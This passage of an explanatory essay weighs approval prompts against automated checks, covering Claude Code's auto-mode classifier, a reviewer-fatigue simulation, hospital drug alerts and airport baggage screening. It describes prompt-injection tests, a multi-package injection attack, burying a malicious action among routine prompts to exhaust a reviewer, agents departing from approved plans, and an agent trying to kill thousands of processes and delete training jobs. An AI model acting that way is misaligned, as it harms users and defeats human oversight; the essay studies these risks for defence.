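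Some of those 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action, and others were discovered only afterwards. So the set includes dangers that attentive people caught, and the classifier may have missed some of them. The tester study could hardly show people catching dangers that a classifier misses, because it used clearly dangerous commands. For example, a developer can refuse to delete a code branch because they know a colleague depends on it, which is information no classifier has.

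Miss rates vary with the hazards a tester plants. When the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, the classifier missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the environment it was protecting. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an outside stress test on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic's 17%. They attribute the difference to the different workload.

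The most impressive result in the August post is the least informative about the classifier. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic commissioned, tested three Claude models in auto mode against 72 *prompt injections*, attacks that hide instructions in a web page or file the agent will read. It ran each attack ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the models. But Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09% of the attacks even with the permission checks switched off, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop. Repeats of one attack are also not independent, so it is safer to apply the rule of three to the 72 attacks, which raises the upper limit on the success rate from about 0.4% to about 4%.

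Anthropic also cites the payroll company Gusto, where the classifier had blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May. Anthropic calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". This argument relies on how often the classifier fires, and it fails for the same reason as the argument from 97% approval. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured in March, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block, so false alarms alone could produce Gusto's figure. Anthropic also describes three internal incidents, which are more useful because it specifies the harm in each. In one, the agent tried to shut down about two thousand running processes and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors.

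### Whether the prompt deserved to go

Anthropic sells the product, designed the tests and benefits from the change. It reports that business users in auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, and agents that run for hours without stopping make its newer models more attractive. This conflict of interest is a reason for somebody else to repeat the tests, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

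The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, since they were working on someone else's code in an artificial environment. A developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully. Knowing they were being evaluated could have made the testers more careful or, just as easily, more confident that nothing bad could happen. Still, developers with more at stake would need a catch rate more than six times the testers' to match the classifier on these commands. That seems unlikely for people who see hundreds of prompts, given how many of them had already switched the prompts off.

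The comparison leaves out false alarms, which matter because a check that blocks more of everything will also catch more dangerous commands. Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, and the classifier's 0.4% false-alarm rate comes from an earlier test on Anthropic employees' work. That low rate makes overblocking an implausible explanation for the classifier's 89% catch rate, but a stronger study would have measured catch rates and false-alarm rates for both the testers and the classifier in the same sessions.

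A larger gap in the evidence is that Anthropic compared auto mode with an average user clicking through prompts, not with a careful reviewer. In March it had already said that the switch is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. In August it similarly advised users to still review the agent's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production systems. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026), a trade-press report, repeats this advice alongside the test results.

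The advice is sensible, but it works only if people remember to follow it. Vonk had chosen auto mode for himself in June, knowing what it did and accepting the blame if it went wrong. He points out that a default also applies to people who have never thought about it. Someone who has never heard of permission modes won't know to switch modes before changing a live database. It would be safer for the program to recognise risky actions like this and require approval only for those. Claude Code does this for a few actions, such as certain deletions of critical folders, and administrators can add their own rules.

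Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. But he notes that the classifier missed 11% of dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection. In an attack that he thinks no version of auto mode could stop, the instructions for a software package tell the agent to download some model files with a second package before running the tests, and the second package steals the user's data. Each command looks like normal development work. Willison prefers to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could cause harm, so that less depends on anyone's approval.

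The evidence supports retiring the prompt as the routine check for people who click through it, because it caught little and added almost nothing to the classifier. It doesn't support removing a careful person from a small number of consequential decisions. Anthropic doesn't mention setting a pass mark before the study, so it appears to have decided after seeing the evidence rather than by applying a kill condition.

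### A model of a tiring reviewer

Asking a person for more approvals could make a system less safe if the person's attention runs out. Turan (2026) simulates this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. In the simulation, an automatic guard gives each of an agent's actions a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold run without review, and the guard *escalates* the others (sends them to a person). A dangerous action can get through because the guard scores it too low or because the person is too tired to notice it.

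Turan assumes that the reviewer's reliability r, the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on ℓ, the number of reviews so far:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

A reviewer with capacity C catches everything in the first C reviews. Each further review lowers reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, reliability is 60% at the 45th review and reaches 20% at the 65th.

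Turan ran this on 125 agent actions. If the guard escalates all of them to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the first 25 get a perfect review, the next 40 get a steadily worse one, and the last 60 get a review that misses four dangers in five. Raising the threshold spares the reviewer some of these, at the price of letting the guard wave through some dangerous actions. The simulation gave these results:

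| Reviewer's capacity C | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything is worse in every row. Turan stresses that this follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. No human reviewer took part. The range of 64% to 72% is also a poor guide for choosing settings, because Turan chose mostly hard cases and labelled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking, so a perfect guard would have escalated 66% of them. In ordinary coding work, where dangerous actions are rare, the best share would probably be far lower.

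The labels are also uncertain. They reflect Turan's own judgement, and three versions of a language model, told to act as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer, agreed only moderately when they labelled the same actions (Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

Anthropic's tester study suggests how Turan's model would change with real people. The model's reviewer catches every dangerous action at first, while the testers caught about 17% early in a session. If the curve started at 17% but kept its shape, the best share of actions to escalate would stay the same, because every catch rate would shrink in proportion. But with a capacity of 25, the best policy would let through about 90% of dangerous actions, and escalating every action would let through about 93%. Choosing the right number of prompts would then matter much less than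 finding a better reviewer.

The formula also leaves out recovery. It only lets load accumulate, but a reviewer who took a break after every 25 reviews and came back fresh could check all 125 actions perfectly. A study could measure whether people recover from approval fatigue, and how quickly.

Under the same assumptions, an attacker who wants one malicious action approved can bury it among harmless ones that also trigger prompts. In Turan's simulation with a capacity of 25, a guard that escalates 88% of routine actions lets the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that escalates 26% begins to fail after about 100. Security teams already know this tactic from attackers who flood them with alerts, and Turan does not claim the idea as new. An organisation that adds prompts for safety may therefore be giving an attacker a way to wear down its reviewer.

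### Oversight that wears down the overseer

Turan's reviewer tires within one sitting, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer" over months and years too. In their account, users are trying to get work done while also judging whether each step is safe, and the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Developers cope by taking shortcuts, such as trusting the agent to follow its plan or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. But an agent can depart from a plan that the user read carefully, which weakens the case for relying on plan reviews even though users reject 39% of plans.

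Over time, people who hand work to a machine get less practice at it. Mitchell and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an "irony of automation" in which operators become less prepared to step in when a machine fails as the machine does more of the work. They also cite studies linking heavy AI use to weaker critical thinking and poorer vigilance, and warn that beginners may never acquire the skills needed for reviewing.

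They also describe a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on user approval, and tired users approve quickly, especially when the agent's explanation is fluent and confident. If developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour agents that produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which makes careful review even less likely. This can happen without anyone intending it whenever approval is used as a measure of correct action.

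Anthropic responded to poor human review by replacing most of it, whereas Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to support it. They group their remedies under six headings:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The reviewer records a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answers a question such as what evidence would change their mind |
| Decision design | The agent asks for fewer approvals, presents a finished unit of work for a single review, and leaves mechanical checks to software |
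| Behavioural monitoring | The organisation watches for review times that fall while approval rates stay constant, and plants known errors ("canaries") |
| Training and exercises | Reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI and learn to notice when their attention flags |
| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks and share long jobs in shifts |
| Role design | Reviewers have the necessary expertise, do not benefit from an approval and have no output targets that punish careful reading |

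Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed canary should trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. Airports have long tested baggage screeners similarly, with planted targets. Review times are easier to collect, but a fall in them is harder to interpret because reviewers also get faster as they learn the job. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers could reuse the data to judge performance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing any better.

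One objection they consider is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks a person to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan, which is harder to follow. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but say that a weary reviewer may not read an explanation and that a fluent explanation can increase misplaced trust. A third is that better-trained AI systems will make human oversight unnecessary. They answer that this depends on advances no one has yet demonstrated, and that the usual training relies on the same human approvals whose quality is in doubt.

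The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues has stronger evidence for the problem than for the remedies. Much of that evidence comes from other kinds of automation, and the cited evidence of reduced brain connectivity comes from people writing essays with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues did not test the remedies on people supervising coding agents. Early evidence also suggests that users dislike designs that make them rely less on AI, so if a company adds friction, its customers may switch it off, as Claude Code's users did with the prompts.

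The argument about lost practice also applies to auto mode's fallback. After three blocks in a row, Claude Code returns the decisions to a user who may not have reviewed a command all day. That user has less context and less practice than someone who approved every step. But the prompt is now rare and follows a warning that something may be wrong, so the user has more reason to read it. The tester study did not cover this situation, since its dangerous command appeared among routine prompts. Anthropic could measure which effect is stronger by planting a dangerous command just after the fallback and counting how many users refuse it.

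## Drug warnings in hospitals

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, the prescribing software compares the order with the patient's record and a database of known dangers. If it finds a problem, such as an allergy or a bad interaction with another drug, it interrupts the order with a warning. An interaction warning usually describes the possible harm and often recommends monitoring the patient, changing the dose or stopping a drug, according to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*. The doctor then changes the order or overrides the warning, often by choosing a reason from a menu.

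Hospital software shows a drug warning only when it has detected a possible danger, unlike Claude Code's old prompts, which appeared before routine commands. Doctors still override most drug warnings.

### How often doctors override warnings

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. A 2026 preprint by O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed reviewed 44 studies of interaction warnings and found a pooled override rate of 79.8%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports that prescribers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital received 101,492 allergy warnings in 2023 and overrode 98.9% of them.

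One reason is that the software also warns about drugs related to those on the patient's allergy list. Only 9.7% of the Alabama warnings concerned the listed drug itself. The rest concerned a related drug, such as codeine for a patient with a recorded morphine allergy. The number of warnings adds to the problem. In two Saudi hospitals, inpatient orders produced 323 warnings for every 100 drugs, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. Timing also matters. A clinician quoted in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) dismisses reminders about a patient's resuscitation status because they appear when the clinician has opened the chart to do something else.

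### Justified and unjustified overrides

A high override rate can mean that the warnings are bad or that the people reading them are tired (hospitals call this *alert fatigue*, which is similar to approval fatigue). To tell the two apart, researchers have pharmacists or doctors read the patients' charts and judge whether each override was justified under clinical guidelines. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of justified overrides ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

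The type of warning explains some of that range. The review includes a study by Nanji and colleagues of outpatient prescribing, which found these results for four types. The last column is calculated from the other two and assumes that the overrides the researchers judged were typical.

| Warning about | Override rate | Justified share of overrides | Unjustified overrides per 100 warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
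| Allergy | 77% | 92% | 6 |
| Dose for weak kidneys | 78% | 12% | 69 |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 53 |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5 |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney warnings equally often, but they were usually right to override the allergy warnings and usually wrong to override the kidney warnings. A hospital that retired every warning with an override rate above 75% would retire both types.

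A doctor can override a warning and still act on it, for example by keeping the drug but ordering an extra blood test. Poly and colleagues list monitoring the patient as recommended among the most common reasons for overriding an interaction warning. But the recorded reasons are unreliable. In Alabama, doctors gave the reason "Interaction noted, will take precautions" for 43% of overrides, but doctors there told the researchers informally that they often pick a meaningless reason, such as the default.

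The Alabama data contain evidence for both bad warnings and tired readers. In 70% of cases the patient had received the drug before, and Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital might be able to suppress 52% to 70% of the warnings safely. The lower figure is easier to defend because it counts only patients who received the drug after staff had recorded the allergy. If a patient received the drug on the allergy list only before then, one of those doses may have caused the reaction. Even the lower figure depends on the assumption that patients who received a drug tolerated it.

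The override rate hardly varied with the content of the warning, which suggests that doctors had tired of reading the warnings. The rate was 98.9% when the patient had received the drug before, 98.8% when there was no record of that, and 98.5% when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. Doctors who overrode warnings automatically could produce these rates, but perfectly alert doctors would produce almost the same ones if only about 1% of warnings in each group deserved attention. Only a review of the charts could show which explanation is correct.

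The override rate would also be a poor way to judge any cut in the number of warnings. If the hospital suppressed every warning about a drug the patient had received before, about 30,000 warnings would remain, and doctors would still override 98.8% of them unless their habits changed.

Other studies suggest that the quality of the warnings matters a great deal. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, reviewers found only 28 of 382 warnings (7.3%) clinically relevant, though the researchers had chosen the drugs because doctors often overrode their warnings. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, primary care practices had screened out many unimportant interaction warnings, and clinicians accepted 40% of the 24,849 that remained. Fatigue or poor judgement persisted, however. Reviewers found 158 unjustified overrides among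 the 496 they checked from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often. Some of these put patients at risk of sharp falls in blood pressure or of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction.

Much less is known about harm. Five of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review measured injuries from drugs, and all five linked unjustified overrides to an increase. This shows that some warnings were worth heeding, but not how many injuries the whole system prevents. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a systematic review of the literature to the end of 2024, calls the effect of interaction-checking software on patients unproven. Only five of the 44 studies in the preprint by O'Sullivan and colleagues assessed clinical outcomes.

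### Clickbusters

In 2020, Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville asked its clinicians to repair or retire its computer warnings. Its announcement, *VUMC Clickbusters program helps reduce EHR alerts* (2022), describes this as a grassroots programme to reduce alert fatigue. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) gives the details.

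Vanderbilt had 419 alerts, which fired 488,425 times a week. Most firings were passive messages, but 42,982 interrupted somebody's work. Staff accepted 1.5% of all firings and 9.1% of the interruptions. These figures are not specific to drug warnings, because the alerts covered many other subjects, such as flu vaccination and suicide screening.

Twenty-four people took part over two rounds of about three months. Most were clinicians whom Vanderbilt had already trained to customise its record system, and five had no such certificate. Each participant chose one or more alerts from a list and worked through ten steps:

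1. Study the alert's logic and when it fires.
2. Look at how often it fires and how often staff accept it.
3. Look up its history and find the people who built it.
4. See it as a user does, by reading a sample of firings and the comments left with overrides.
5. Review the clinical evidence.
6. Decide whether the alert should exist at all and, if so, how to improve it.
7. Discuss the proposed change with clinical and technical leaders.
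8. Make the change in a development copy of the system.
9. Test it and release it.
10. Measure the result and share it.

The organisers made a competition of it. They gave each group of alerts a burden score, equal to its total firings plus ten times the number of interruptions that staff overrode. The flu vaccination alerts had 39,740 firings and 6,681 overridden interruptions, for a score of 106,550. Participants earned more points for working on burdensome or complicated alerts, and the winners received a "golden mouse" trophy and a gift card.

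The participants reviewed 84 alerts. They left 32 unchanged, modified 42 and turned off 10. One of the modified alerts had interrupted people's work to warn about high blood pressure in children. The participants replaced the interruption with a small indicator beside the reading.

Weekly firings fell by 71,227. McCoy and colleagues report this as 15.43%, the sum of the percentages for the two rounds, but it is 14.6% of the 488,425 weekly firings at the start. A single unnecessary alert about chronic care management accounted for 40,813 of the 71,227, and a primary care doctor without the customisation certificate removed it. All the other changes together reduced firings by about 6%.

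Even that 6% may be somewhat too high. The pandemic and the seasons also affected firings, so the team adjusted for the change in unmodified alerts. If those fired 20% less often, it counted 80% of the fall in the modified ones. This correction is right for an alert that somebody turned off, but too small for one that stayed on. If a modification had no effect and the alert fell from 100 firings to 80, in line with the unmodified alerts, the method would still attribute 16 of the 20 fewer firings to the modification.

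McCoy and colleagues do not report whether harm to patients rose or fell. The last step was for participants to monitor related measures of clinical quality, but the published results are counts of alerts and firings. These results show that Vanderbilt removed many interruptions, but they do not establish whether doing so was safe. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, a 2025 study, concludes that hospitals can reduce the volume of alerts without compromising safety, but rare harms are hard to exclude. By the rule of three, if 3,000 orders followed a warning's removal without an injury, the injury rate could still be 1 in 1,000.

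McCoy and colleagues reply to this kind of worry that the status quo is not necessarily safe either, since useless alerts distract people from useful ones. They recommend trying a change on a small group first and keeping the old version in case it is needed again. This seems a reasonable way to retire a warning when nobody can directly measure its effect on harm.

Such pruning may be unusual. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), based on interviews with 22 staff at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, found that the hospital considered an alert successful if it worked as designed, whatever its acceptance rate or effect on patients, and modified or retired few existing alerts. Regulation can also hinder pruning. An expert panel at the Mayo Clinic reviewed eight of the clinic's most frequently overridden alerts and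 attributed four to regulatory requirements.

### Warnings that stopped working

Clickbusters focused on the noisiest alerts. A broken alert that never fires has a burden score of zero, so it would come last on the list. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) reports two alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital that had partly or completely stopped firing without anyone noticing.

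The first concerned amiodarone, a heart rhythm drug that often damages the thyroid. A reminder suggested ordering a thyroid test for patients who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. In November 2009, somebody changed the drug's internal code from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the reminder, which still checked for code 40.

In February 2013, more than three years later, one of the researchers used this reminder as an example while demonstrating the software. It failed to appear for several test patients who should have triggered it. The hospital fixed it the next day.

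The reminder never stopped firing completely. It still worked for patients who were already taking amiodarone, because they kept the old code, but it failed for patients who started the drug after the change. The reminder wasn't due until a patient had taken the drug for a year, so nothing looked different for the first year. After that, firings slowly declined as new patients replaced old ones. Over the whole period the reminder fired 23,519 times, against an estimated 33,293 if it had worked. A kill condition that required a year without firings would never have been met, even though the reminder's sensitivity for new patients was zero.

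The discovery led the team to plot the firings of all 201 active alerts. The graphs showed that an alert suggesting lead tests for two-year-olds had slowed abruptly in 2009, stopped, and resumed in 2011, while similar alerts for children aged one, three and four had continued normally. Massachusetts law requires regular lead testing of children. Over 850 days, the alert failed to fire an estimated 176,708 times, but this affected far fewer children because the alert could fire several times for one child.

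Somebody had apparently edited the wrong rule. It now had two extra conditions, on the child's sex and smoking status, with no values filled in, so no child could ever meet them. The official change log did not mention the edit and the automatic log was faulty, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened. Somebody had later removed the conditions, again without recording it, so the alert was working again before anyone investigated.

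People noticed the opposite kind of failure much sooner, because a doctor can see a ridiculous warning but is unlikely to notice when one is missing. After a software upgrade, alerts across the system fired about 859,000 more times than expected, and the record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled with suggestions for mammograms and cholesterol tests. Users complained immediately. They also quickly reported a fault that produced unnecessary suggestions of aspirin and similar drugs, although it took several weeks to fix.

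Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, who are responsible for hospitals' clinical software. Of the 29 who responded, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 had them at least once a year. User reports were the most common way of finding malfunctions (24 respondents), and only 6 respondents had found any by reviewing performance reports. None was totally confident that their hospital would catch every malfunction before it reached users. The sample was small and not representative, so the results can't establish how common malfunctions are nationally. The survey probably undercounts silent failures, since users rarely report them.

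In *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018) later reported similar patterns across organisations and record systems, with software upgrades and changes to codes again among the causes. In *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022) described nine cases involving the way a patient is given a drug, such as by mouth or on the skin. Some faults caused false alarms, and others kept alerts from firing when they should have.

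### Testing a quiet warning and monitoring its firing rate

If a control stops firing, the organisation should first test whether it still works, and consider retiring it only if it does. The lead-test alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital stopped firing, apparently because somebody had edited it by accident. If the hospital had retired alerts for being silent, it could have removed that one.

Hospital warnings are easy to test. Staff create an imaginary patient who should trigger the warning and check whether it appears, which is a seeded test that puts no patient at risk. Wright and colleagues recommend testing in the live system after any change to the alerts and after major upgrades, and including alerts that nobody meant to change. They also recommend that someone other than the builder run the test. The imaginary patient's record has to be up to date. An amiodarone prescription from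 before November 2009 would have carried the old code, so the broken reminder would have passed the test.

Monitoring can prompt a test of an alert before its firing rate reaches zero. The hospital forecasts how often the alert should fire, compares the forecast with the actual count, and investigates a large difference in either direction. Wright and colleagues made their estimates afterwards, using a simple forecast of this kind that allowed for gradual growth and quieter weekends. A hospital could run the same calculation every day.

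The more often an alert normally fires, the sooner a hospital should suspect a problem when it stops. If firings are independent and m are expected in a period, the chance of seeing none is e^−m, which falls to 5% when m is about 3. A hospital should therefore become suspicious within a day if the alert normally fires 200 times a day, but only after about three months if it normally fires once a month. Real firings cluster, because one patient can trigger several, so a hospital should wait somewhat longer before concluding that something is wrong.

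A slow decline is harder to detect. The amiodarone reminder should have fired about 850 times a month but averaged about 600, and the count changed little from one month to the next. Comparing the monthly count with a forecast based on the years before the code change would have revealed the gap sooner. Comparing it with the number of patients taking amiodarone would be better still, since that would also show whether doctors were prescribing less of the drug.

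More sophisticated statistics can automate the comparison. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* describes earlier research that tested six change-detection methods on four hospital decision-support systems. All six identified the known malfunctions. That is encouraging, but a hospital would also need to know how often each method raises false alarms, because too many would cause alert fatigue in the people monitoring the alerts.

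In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) screened about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic over six months for firing rates that had at least doubled or halved. They excluded the standard interaction and allergy warnings. Eleven alerts produced nearly half of all overrides, and the firing rates of three of these had risen sharply.

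One of the three alerts warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions did not match the patient's infection. Technical staff found no errors or recent changes in it. Interviews with clinical staff suggested that the alerts rose because the clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19 at about that time. A sudden change in how often a control fires is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the control has broken.

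The Mayo method would be less effective at finding broken alerts. The team ranked alerts by how often they fired, so one that never fired would rank near the bottom, and one that stopped working before the six months began would show no change. Monitoring can also miss an alert that has never worked, because there is no working period to compare it with. A hospital can find such alerts by testing every alert on its list with an imaginary patient, including those that have never fired.

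## Airport baggage screening

An imaginary patient is a fair test of hospital software because the software reacts the same way no matter how rare the danger is. But an airport X-ray screener can work for years without seeing a bomb, and experiments show that people get worse at finding things that rarely appear. A check that relies on human eyes therefore tends to become less sensitive as the hazard gets rarer.

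Airports try to counter this by inserting pictures of weapons among the X-ray images of real bags, and government testers try to smuggle fake weapons through. In these seeded tests, screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the inserted pictures, while screeners at US checkpoints reportedly caught 3 of 70 smuggled items.

### Why people miss rare targets

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked 12 people to look for tools in pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects, which roughly imitated X-rayed luggage. Each person searched 200 pictures with a tool prevalence of 50%, 200 at 10% and 2,000 at 1%. They missed 7% of the tools at 50% prevalence and 30% at 1%. The 30% figure is based on only 20 tools per person, or 240 in all, but other researchers have since replicated this *low-prevalence effect* several times. A test that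 hid weapons in half the bags would therefore overstate the share of weapons screeners catch on an ordinary day.

Bombs are far rarer than one bag in a hundred. Mitroff and Biggs studied rarer targets in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, using millions of searches from the game Airport Scanner. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some players may never have learned what the rarest items looked like, so 27% is not an estimate for trained screeners.

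Psychologists have proposed three main explanations, which call for different repairs:

- Early quitting: after a long run of correct "nothing here" answers, people give up each search sooner. Slowing them down should help.
- Motor error: people see the target, but they have already pressed the "nothing here" key out of habit. An undo key should help.
- A shifted decision threshold: people look at the target but want more evidence before they report it, because the answer is nearly always no. They may need to meet targets more often.

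Wolfe and colleagues favoured early quitting as the explanation for missed rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff tested another explanation, motor error, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* by giving 10 of their 20 participants a key that reversed their previous answer.

| Prevalence | Missed without an undo key | Missed by the undo group before corrections | Missed by the undo group after corrections |
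|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

The key let people correct more than half of their initial misses on rare targets, so motor error caused a large part of the problem in this task. But the remaining misses still rose from 4% to 10% as targets became rarer, and with ten people a difference can easily fail to reach statistical significance. Fleck and Mitroff therefore go too far in concluding that prevalence has no effect when people can correct themselves. Their objects also lay separately on a white background, where a tool is harder to mistake once seen than in a crowded suitcase.

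Wolfe and Van Wert looked for a threshold shift by raising target prevalence to 98%. False alarms rose, but people did not answer "present" any faster, according to the abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces in *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010). If fast, habitual answers were the whole cause, the now-frequent "present" answers should have sped up.

The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* finds support for both a threshold shift and early quitting. When targets are rare, people raise fewer false alarms and look at fewer objects in each picture. A manager who saw false alarms and search times falling might think a screener was improving when the screener was missing more threats.

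Haste can't be the full explanation, because slowing people down doesn't solve the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists remedies that failed, including a forced delay before answering and a display of the areas the searcher had not yet looked at. Filming the searchers improved detection overall but did not close the gap between common and rare targets. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) adds mind wandering as a fourth explanation, based on a study of 60 people. Several of these causes probably operate together, in proportions that depend on the task.

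Training doesn't remove the effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues found it in US screeners in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013). Radiologists missed 12% of cancers in a sitting where cancers were common and 30% in their ordinary work, according to WBUR's *Breast Tumors, Like Guns In Luggage, Missed Because They’re Rare* (2011). But an earlier laboratory study that Fleck and Mitroff cite found no significant effect in radiologists. Fleck and Mitroff point out that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan and baggage screeners spend 3 to 5 seconds on a bag, so the quick laboratory searches resemble airport screening more closely.

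### Planting weapons on the screen

Many countries require airports to use *threat image projection*, which plants pictures of weapons in the X-ray images that screeners inspect. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes how the system takes a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb from a library and merges it into the image of a randomly selected passenger's bag. The system chooses the threat's position and angle, and matches its colour and brightness to the materials. When a screener reports the threat, the machine immediately reveals that it was planted.

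The system also records each screener's hit rate, the share of planted images that the screener catches. Under EU rules, a screener who falls below a minimum hit rate must take extra training and pass an image test before returning to work. This is a kill condition for a screener's permission to screen. US screeners also face remedial training if their monthly score is too low. In one June, 501 of the 830 officers at Orlando's airport failed, according to a newspaper report carried by Fox News (2015).

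Short scoring periods make such a rule unreliable. Suppose a screener catches 88% of planted images on average, sees 20 a month and needs 80% to pass (these numbers are invented). That screener will fail about one month in twelve by chance.

Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets improve detection or only measure it. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among L shapes. A T was present in 10% of the pictures. Scattering 50 extra pictures with a T through the task, each followed by feedback, helped the students find a larger share of the ordinary Ts without increasing false alarms.

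The second experiment had two rare targets, a T and an O. When every planted target was a T, people found more of the ordinary Ts but no more of the ordinary Os. Eye movements in a third experiment may explain this, since people looked first at objects that resembled the target planted more often. If the same holds at airports, planting hundreds of images of guns will make screeners better at finding guns but may not help them find a bomb that resembles none of the planted images.

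A fourth experiment compared planted targets with and without feedback. Detection of the frequently planted target improved either way, so Becker and colleagues attribute the benefit mainly to a sense that the target has become more common. They still recommend feedback, partly because the group that received it found 75% of targets, against 68% for the other group. But the feedback group may simply have been better at searching, because the gap did not differ reliably between the blocks with planted targets and those without, where nobody received feedback.

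Searching for letters on a screen is very different from searching luggage, and Becker and colleagues leave open whether varied pictures of weapons might help people find weapons in general. They cite a report that detection was higher at airports that had adopted threat image projection than at those that had not. Outsiders can't check how large the benefit is today, because US performance data are restricted. CREST, a UK security research centre, warns in *What Improves People's Ability to Detect Rare Targets* that planted images may not yet look real enough to make threats seem more common.

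Planting targets can also increase false alarms. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007, and the only one that helped, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, had this effect, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. At an airport, more false alarms would mean more needless bag searches and longer queues.

### When a high score misleads

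Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate the realism of 600 planted images from the screeners' own airport. The screeners judged that 24% contained a visible fault, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Altogether, 34% had at least one of these problems. The share was 8% for images planted in bags and 65% for those planted on loose items in a tray, so planting more of them in bags would be an easy improvement.

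Riz à Porta and colleagues expect the unrealistic images to be easier to catch, which would make the airport's 88% hit rate too high. But even if screeners caught every unrealistic image, they must have caught about 82% of the others to reach 88% overall (0.54 / 0.66). This assumes that the screeners recognised all the faulty images when they rated them, and some faults may affect detection without screeners noticing them.

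The larger uncertainty is whether the library of planted images resembles what an attacker would bring. A screener who learns the library will score higher, even without getting better at detecting anything new. Screeners also rarely see real bombs, so their judgement that an image looks realistic doesn't prove that it is. The score is more trustworthy for comparing screeners, since those who do well on planted images also tend to do well on a separate certification test. A regulator can use it to decide who needs training, but shouldn't treat 88% as the chance of stopping a bomb.

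### Sending testers through the checkpoint

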